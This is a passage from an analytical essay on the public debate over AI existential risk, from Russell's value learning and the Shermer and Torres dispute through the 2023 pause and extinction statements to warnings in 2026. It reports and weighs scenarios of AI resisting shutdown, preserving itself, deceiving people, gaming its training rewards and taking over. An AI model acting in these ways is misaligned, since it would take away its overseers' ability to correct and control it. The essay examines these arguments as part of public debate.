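Brogan's interview answers the charge that Russell thought values were easy to learn, but it doesn't answer Elkus's question. A machine could correctly learn that half a country regards euthanasia as mercy and the other half as murder, but that wouldn't settle what it should do in a hospital. Doing nothing wouldn't be neutral, because it would give one half what they wanted. Conn says that societies, officials, policymakers and the robot's owners will have to decide, and that Russell wants the learning to involve the whole human race as far as possible. These are reasonable candidates, but they will disagree, and Conn doesn't say whose decision should prevail.

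The dispute about *The Birth of a Nation* leads to much the same conclusion. Conn is right that a sensible machine wouldn't learn from one film. It could watch all of them, read the reviews and track how audiences' views changed. But it would still need a reason to give more weight to the critics who condemn *The Birth of a Nation* today than to the crowds who cheered it in 1915, and the films and reviews alone can't supply that reason.

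Matt Scherer, who wrote the blog Law and AI, judged the quarrel more evenly than Conn in *Too smart for our own good?*, a post that the Future of Life Institute republished. He thought much of Elkus's article was "an extended effort to annoy Stuart Russell", and was amused that Elkus had told Russell, who co-wrote the field's textbook, to brush up on his AI history. But he credited Elkus with some good points, including the claim that Russell's talk of "tradeoffs" and "value functions" assumes that a machine should be utilitarian and seek the greatest total good. Scherer was too generous here, because a value function only ranks outcomes. It could rank every plan that involves a lie below every honest one, which is hardly utilitarian. The worry has more force when a machine has to combine many people's rankings, because adding them up is a moral choice that plenty of religious believers and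 individualists would reject.

Scherer also noticed who was missing from the conferences on AI safety. Conn was unfair to Elkus on this subject. Conn has Elkus saying that a "Western, well-off, white male cisgender scientist" like Russell has no right to work on the problem. In the passage Scherer quotes, Elkus asks whether such people should have "the right to determine" how a machine develops human values, and whether everyone else should have a say. He is asking about authority, which a scientist doesn't need in order to do the research. Elkus's ending, which Currier (2016) copied in a blog post, *How to Be Good*, is about who should have the "social, political, and economic power" to make AI obey their values. He rightly says that "no amount of data-driven algorithms is going to solve it". Russell was still facing similar objections years later. When an essay in Noema pointed out that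 people hold no single conception of the good life, he felt that it gave a strawman version of alignment, according to Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*.

FLI had a stake in the dispute. It had organised the open letter that Russell drafted, and Musk had given money for the research the letter called for. Conn writes that if the public develops a distaste for a field, its researchers will find it harder to raise funds. Elkus had made a similar complaint about Musk two years earlier, in that both concerned the harm an article or remark may do, whether or not it is true. The misquotation was real, but FLI's stake is a reason to check the rest of the rebuttal against what Chorost and Elkus wrote. Conn acknowledged that Slate's interview with Russell did "a reasonable job" of explaining his research.

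### Shermer and Torres

Chorost's argument reached a larger audience in March 2017, when Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, used it in his Scientific American column as the last of four reasons for doubting an AI apocalypse. Shermer wrote that if computers "want" to turn the world into paper clips, they must have emotions, and then quoted Chorost's line about rewards and punishments. He left out the robots that evolve a conscience. Without them, the line is much weaker, because it implies only that people would punish a dangerous machine, not that the machine would become any better.

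Shermer's other reasons don't depend on Chorost. He quotes the engineer Alan Winfield, who says that disaster requires a chain of events. We must build an AI equal to a human, it must come to understand itself, improve itself into a superintelligence and start to consume resources, and we must fail to pull the plug. Listing the steps is useful, but the number of them doesn't settle how likely the disaster is. If each of the five has an even chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total is about 3 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance, it is 59 per cent. Shermer also says that AI has developed slowly enough for people to build in checks, and that fears of it project human psychology onto machines. He closes with the "zero percent historical success rate" of apocalyptic predictions. That record is less reassuring than it sounds, because if a prediction of human extinction had come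 true, nobody would be alive to count it.

Shermer made the case at greater length in Skeptic. The opening of *Why Artificial Intelligence is Not an Existential Threat* (Pocketmags) treats the fear of runaway AI as a version of an old myth about humans playing God. Émile Torres, who had written for FLI, answered the article that October in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Shermer had quoted Chorost's claim that an AI without feelings can't want anything. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) calls this perhaps the article's "most egregious error". A bulldozer with a shoe wedged against its throttle can wreck a city without feeling anything. Torres adds the example of a word processor that corrects spelling, much as Conn had done, and that of a heat-seeking missile, borrowed from the mathematician Olle Häggström.

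The heat-seeking missile is the best of these examples. Chorost had said that a machine without feelings couldn't "fight off human resistance", and a driverless bulldozer just keeps going until something stops it, but the missile changes course when its target tries to escape. It is still a very simple device, far from a superintelligence that could outwit everyone who tried to switch it off. Torres argues that an AI might become superintelligent by designing better AIs, which would design better ones in turn, but says "No one really knows" how probable this is. Torres also allows that superintelligence "could very well turn out to be an over-hyped risk", and objects to Shermer's title because nobody could yet be so sure.

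## After ChatGPT: extinction warnings and the charge of self-interest

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within six months two public statements had put the danger from AI in the news. FLI organised the first, the pause letter of March 2023. *FLI open letter* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) reproduces the text. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They were worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as about machines that might eventually outsmart us.

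The second was the extinction statement of 30 May. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised it and quoted its single sentence in the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signers wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the heads of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Goudarzi (2023), reporting for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatures. The statement gave no probability of extinction and proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

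### Two podcasts and a reprinted newsletter

Slate presented more than one view of these warnings, most clearly in two podcast episodes and an article reprinted from a newsletter. It is unclear whether any of these carried the Future Tense label, so they are better evidence about the magazine as a whole than about the section.

Emily Bazelon took the risk seriously on Slate's weekly Political Gabfest. The Week's *Do we need to pause the 'out-of-control' AI arms race* quotes her offering to be "alarmist for a second" and asking whether AI might resemble the atomic bomb or biological weapons, but without any rules to steer or limit it. She cited a survey in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would drive humans "out of life entirely" was 10 per cent, and added, "That's not zero. And I don't see the world preparing for it."

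This was almost certainly the 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which Bazelon described a little loosely. Its respondents were people who had published at two machine-learning conferences, not just staff at AI companies. The 10 per cent figure came from a question about humans losing control of AI, and it covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction. A more general question about extremely bad outcomes produced a median of 5 per cent. Expertise in building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects over decades. But Bazelon's point doesn't depend on the exact number, since few people would board a plane with even a 5 per cent chance of crashing.

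The journalist Karen Hao was more doubtful on What Next: TBD, Slate's podcast about technology and power. The host, Lizzie O'Leary, interviewed her after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and then had to take him back. In the transcript on Podchaser, Hao argues that the board did its job. OpenAI had given its nonprofit board the power to fire a chief executive who led the company away from its mission, and Altman had helped write those rules. Hao says that if even this arrangement failed when the board used its power, AI companies can't be left to regulate themselves.

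Asked about existential risk, Hao called it "extremely hypothetical". She pointed out that scientists don't agree on what intelligence is and questioned whether a digital system could act in the physical world, since people can do dangerous things partly because they have bodies. Both objections are weak. Bostrom's argument depends on a machine that predicts and plans well, whether or not anyone calls it intelligent, and a program with an internet connection could pay, persuade or deceive people who do have bodies. Hao also described a machine whose objective is to perpetuate its own existence, which is close to the story Bostrom had rejected in Slate nine years earlier. In his version, the machine protects itself so that it can finish some other job.

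Her argument about secrecy was stronger. She said OpenAI withholds information partly on the grounds that releasing it would be dangerous. As a result, a patient may not know whose AI a doctor is using, or whom to challenge when it makes a mistake, and regulators can't write sensible rules for systems they can't trace. Talk of danger benefits the company here by giving it a reason not to answer questions.

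### Who gains from a warning?

Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, made the charge of self-interest directly. Slate reprinted his article in November 2023 and told readers that claims about AI killing everyone sounded "awfully convenient". The version TheWrap published, *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback*, is gentler in places. Kantrowitz accepts that the "doomers" may have reached their conclusions in good faith and says that worrying about AI safety "isn't wrongheaded". He objects that companies with plenty to gain have helped make the doomers prominent.

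He argues that alarm makes politicians feel they must act, and that strict rules would suit the big companies, which already have departments to deal with regulation, unlike startups and open-source developers (who publish their models for others to use). Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, had just called mandatory licences for AI work a "massively, colossally dumb idea". Garry Tan, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, told Kantrowitz that doomers could be "unintentionally aiding big tech firms".

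The charge of self-interest is economically plausible. If complying with a licence costs $2 million a year, a company with billions in revenue will hardly notice, while a startup with ten employees may have to close. Two weeks before he signed the extinction statement, Altman asked the US Senate for an agency to license powerful AI systems, though he said the rules should not hold back smaller companies.

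The pause letter fits the theory less well. OpenAI had the most powerful public model, so a halt to training anything stronger would have given its rivals time to catch up. Some of those rivals signed, including Musk, who founded his own AI company that year, and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. A cynic could say that Musk and Mostaque wanted to slow the leader down, and that Altman wanted to keep everyone else out. Both accusations may be true, but if self-interest can explain a warning from any company, it doesn't help much in telling sincere warnings from insincere ones.

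Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked early signers of the letter why they had signed. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), they report that relatively few feared AI would soon destroy humanity, and many were more concerned about the pace of competition between the big companies. The interviewees read and approved what the students wrote about them, which guards against misquotation but not against flattering accounts of their own motives. Those who replied may also not have been typical. Still, the interviews show that not all of the letter's supporters were doomers. Gary Marcus, who signed, told his newsletter's readers that his own scenarios were about "mediocre AI" in the hands of criminals and terrorists.

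Even if every executive who signed the extinction statement did so for money, the statement could still be true. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that AI poses a serious danger, and that executives would sign 80 per cent of the time whether or not the danger was real. The signatures then give the reader no reason to change the 10 per cent estimate. If the reader thinks executives would sign 80 per cent of the time when the danger was real but only 40 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the estimate should rise to about 18 per cent. It should fall only if the reader thinks executives are more likely to sign when there is no danger, which would be an odd belief because the supposed danger is their own product.

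Self-interest is a reason to set aside a person's warning and look for one from someone without that interest. Hinton had left Google that May so that he could speak freely about the risks. The Columbia Journalism Review asked whether the makers of AI were any different from the founders of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, who had worked on the Manhattan Project. The comparison is helpful because having built the atomic bomb didn't make those scientists wrong about what it could do.

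Kantrowitz also didn't apply his suspicion evenly. He quotes Yann LeCun, who accused FLI president Max Tegmark of exploiting "preposterous" concerns. LeCun worked for Meta, which was giving its AI models away and would have suffered from restrictions on open source. Tan's company invests in the startups he thought regulation would hurt. These interests don't make LeCun and Tan wrong either.

After describing what big companies would gain, Kantrowitz concludes, "That's probably why you're hearing so much about AI destroying the world." This explains only part of the publicity. The executives' signatures surely attracted attention, but Slate had published Bostrom's warning in 2014, more than a year before OpenAI existed, and the argument has hardly changed since.

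The article does give some reasons to doubt the danger itself. One is a new paper suggesting that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can't do much beyond what was in their training data. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan commented that if so, "the gravy train will run out soon". This was a real argument against the doomers because it concerned what the machines could do, but it has held up poorly. By November 2026 Narayanan himself expected AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

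Kantrowitz also criticizes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s. Yudkowsky told a TED audience that a smarter and uncaring machine would find a way to kill us, and Kantrowitz objects that he "didn't know how or why". But Kantrowitz then quotes a possible reason, that the machine might not want people to build a competitor. And a person can expect to lose without knowing how, as a beginner does against a chess grandmaster. The beginner, however, knows that the grandmaster is real and that they are playing the same game. Yudkowsky still has to show that a machine with such an advantage is likely to exist, and that people couldn't stop it from using that advantage.

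Kantrowitz also brings up Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who took customers' money while supporting effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much AI safety research. His fraud is a good reason to check the accounts of people who promise to save the world, but it isn't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

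Critics often combine the charge of self-interest with the charge that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing. A columnist for The Markup (2024) makes both, suggesting that frightening talk may just be marketing, since the more dangerous a technology sounds, the more attention and money it gets. The columnist notes that investors had valued OpenAI at $80 billion, but says the "real problem" is that this "shiny-object narrative" distracts from software that already makes predictions about people's lives. The valuation is weak evidence for the marketing theory, because ChatGPT's popularity would explain it just as well.

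The distraction claim is older than the column. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", about the biases and environmental impact of large language models, was one of the main papers cited in the pause letter. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that the paper's authors were among the letter's harshest critics. They wanted regulators to deal with present harms and the companies responsible for them. Hao gave O'Leary examples of such harms: self-driving cars that had killed pedestrians, facial recognition systems that had contributed to the wrongful arrest of Black men, and hiring software that had learned to reject women.

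Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether the distraction happens. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about various risks. If the critics were right, people who had read about catastrophe should have become less worried about present harms such as bias.

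The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction, whichever headlines they had read. Gilardi concluded that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", according to the University of Zurich.

This is good evidence against one version of the claim, that a person has a fixed supply of worry, but it is weaker evidence about institutions. A legislator has limited hours and a newspaper has a limited front page, and a few headlines in a survey can't show how either would divide them. In Future Tense's April 2016 series on killer AI, for instance, superintelligence took up space that could have gone to weapons, although the editors had given algorithms a month of their own. To establish this kind of distraction, someone would have to count hearings, articles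 or research grants and show that one subject took time, space or money from the other.

Another result makes the public version of the claim look even less likely. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied how to get people to engage with AI policy and found that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public action. People avoid thinking about death, have trouble imagining exponential growth and can't easily connect the end of the world to their own lives. Their concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If extinction warnings hold the public's attention so poorly, they are unlikely to be drawing much of it away from those subjects.

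AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns for the accountable use of AI, makes a better argument for putting present systems first. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that the group also takes long-term risks seriously, but that extreme positions, hopeful or fearful, weaken the governance of AI. This criticism would matter even if long-term risks distracted nobody from present ones, because a law written for an imagined superintelligence might do little to control either a hiring program or the superintelligence itself.

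### Other outlets and the warnings of 2026

Other outlets also published sceptics, but some took a clearer side than Slate did. In 2018 Vox published Kelsey Piper's long explainer "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity". When the pause letter appeared, the technology newsletter Platformer responded with "The AI industry really should slow down a little". The Markup's columnist took the opposite side. Slate's audience could hear Bazelon's alarm in the spring of 2023 and read Kantrowitz's suspicion that autumn, much as Future Tense's readers had found both Tilli and Chorost in earlier years.

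No pause followed the letter. Six months later, Albergotti (2023) observed in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only adopted AI faster. Public talk of extinction then faded. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), people began using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties, and "we just stopped talking about the end of the world."

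Some of the experts later became more worried. In March 2023 Hinton said only that it was "not inconceivable" for AI to wipe out humanity, and that it wouldn't happen in the next year or two. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the same audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported both warnings in "Sock puppets" (November 2026).

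Christiano's reason for concern is more useful than his timetable. He fears that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, so they learn to game the grading, like the call-centre workers who hang up on difficult customers. Researchers can look for this behaviour in existing systems, which makes the concern much less hypothetical than it was when Hao spoke to O'Leary. Getting from a model that cheats on its tests to one that takes over still requires a further argument, and Christiano's standing in the field can't replace it.

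Narayanan's later position is closer to the questions Future Tense asked at the start. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They regard AI as transformative and take seriously the prospect of AI automating its own research, but expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. They therefore want to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Garreau had raised a similar concern when he asked about governing technologies that "barely exist yet", though there is no sign that they got the idea from him or from Slate.

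Resilience is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to settle the forecast first. Better-protected computer networks would help against ordinary criminals as well as against a machine trying to seize resources. But much of resilience consists of recovering from failures and learning from them, which is impossible after extinction, so protection against extinction has to work the first time.
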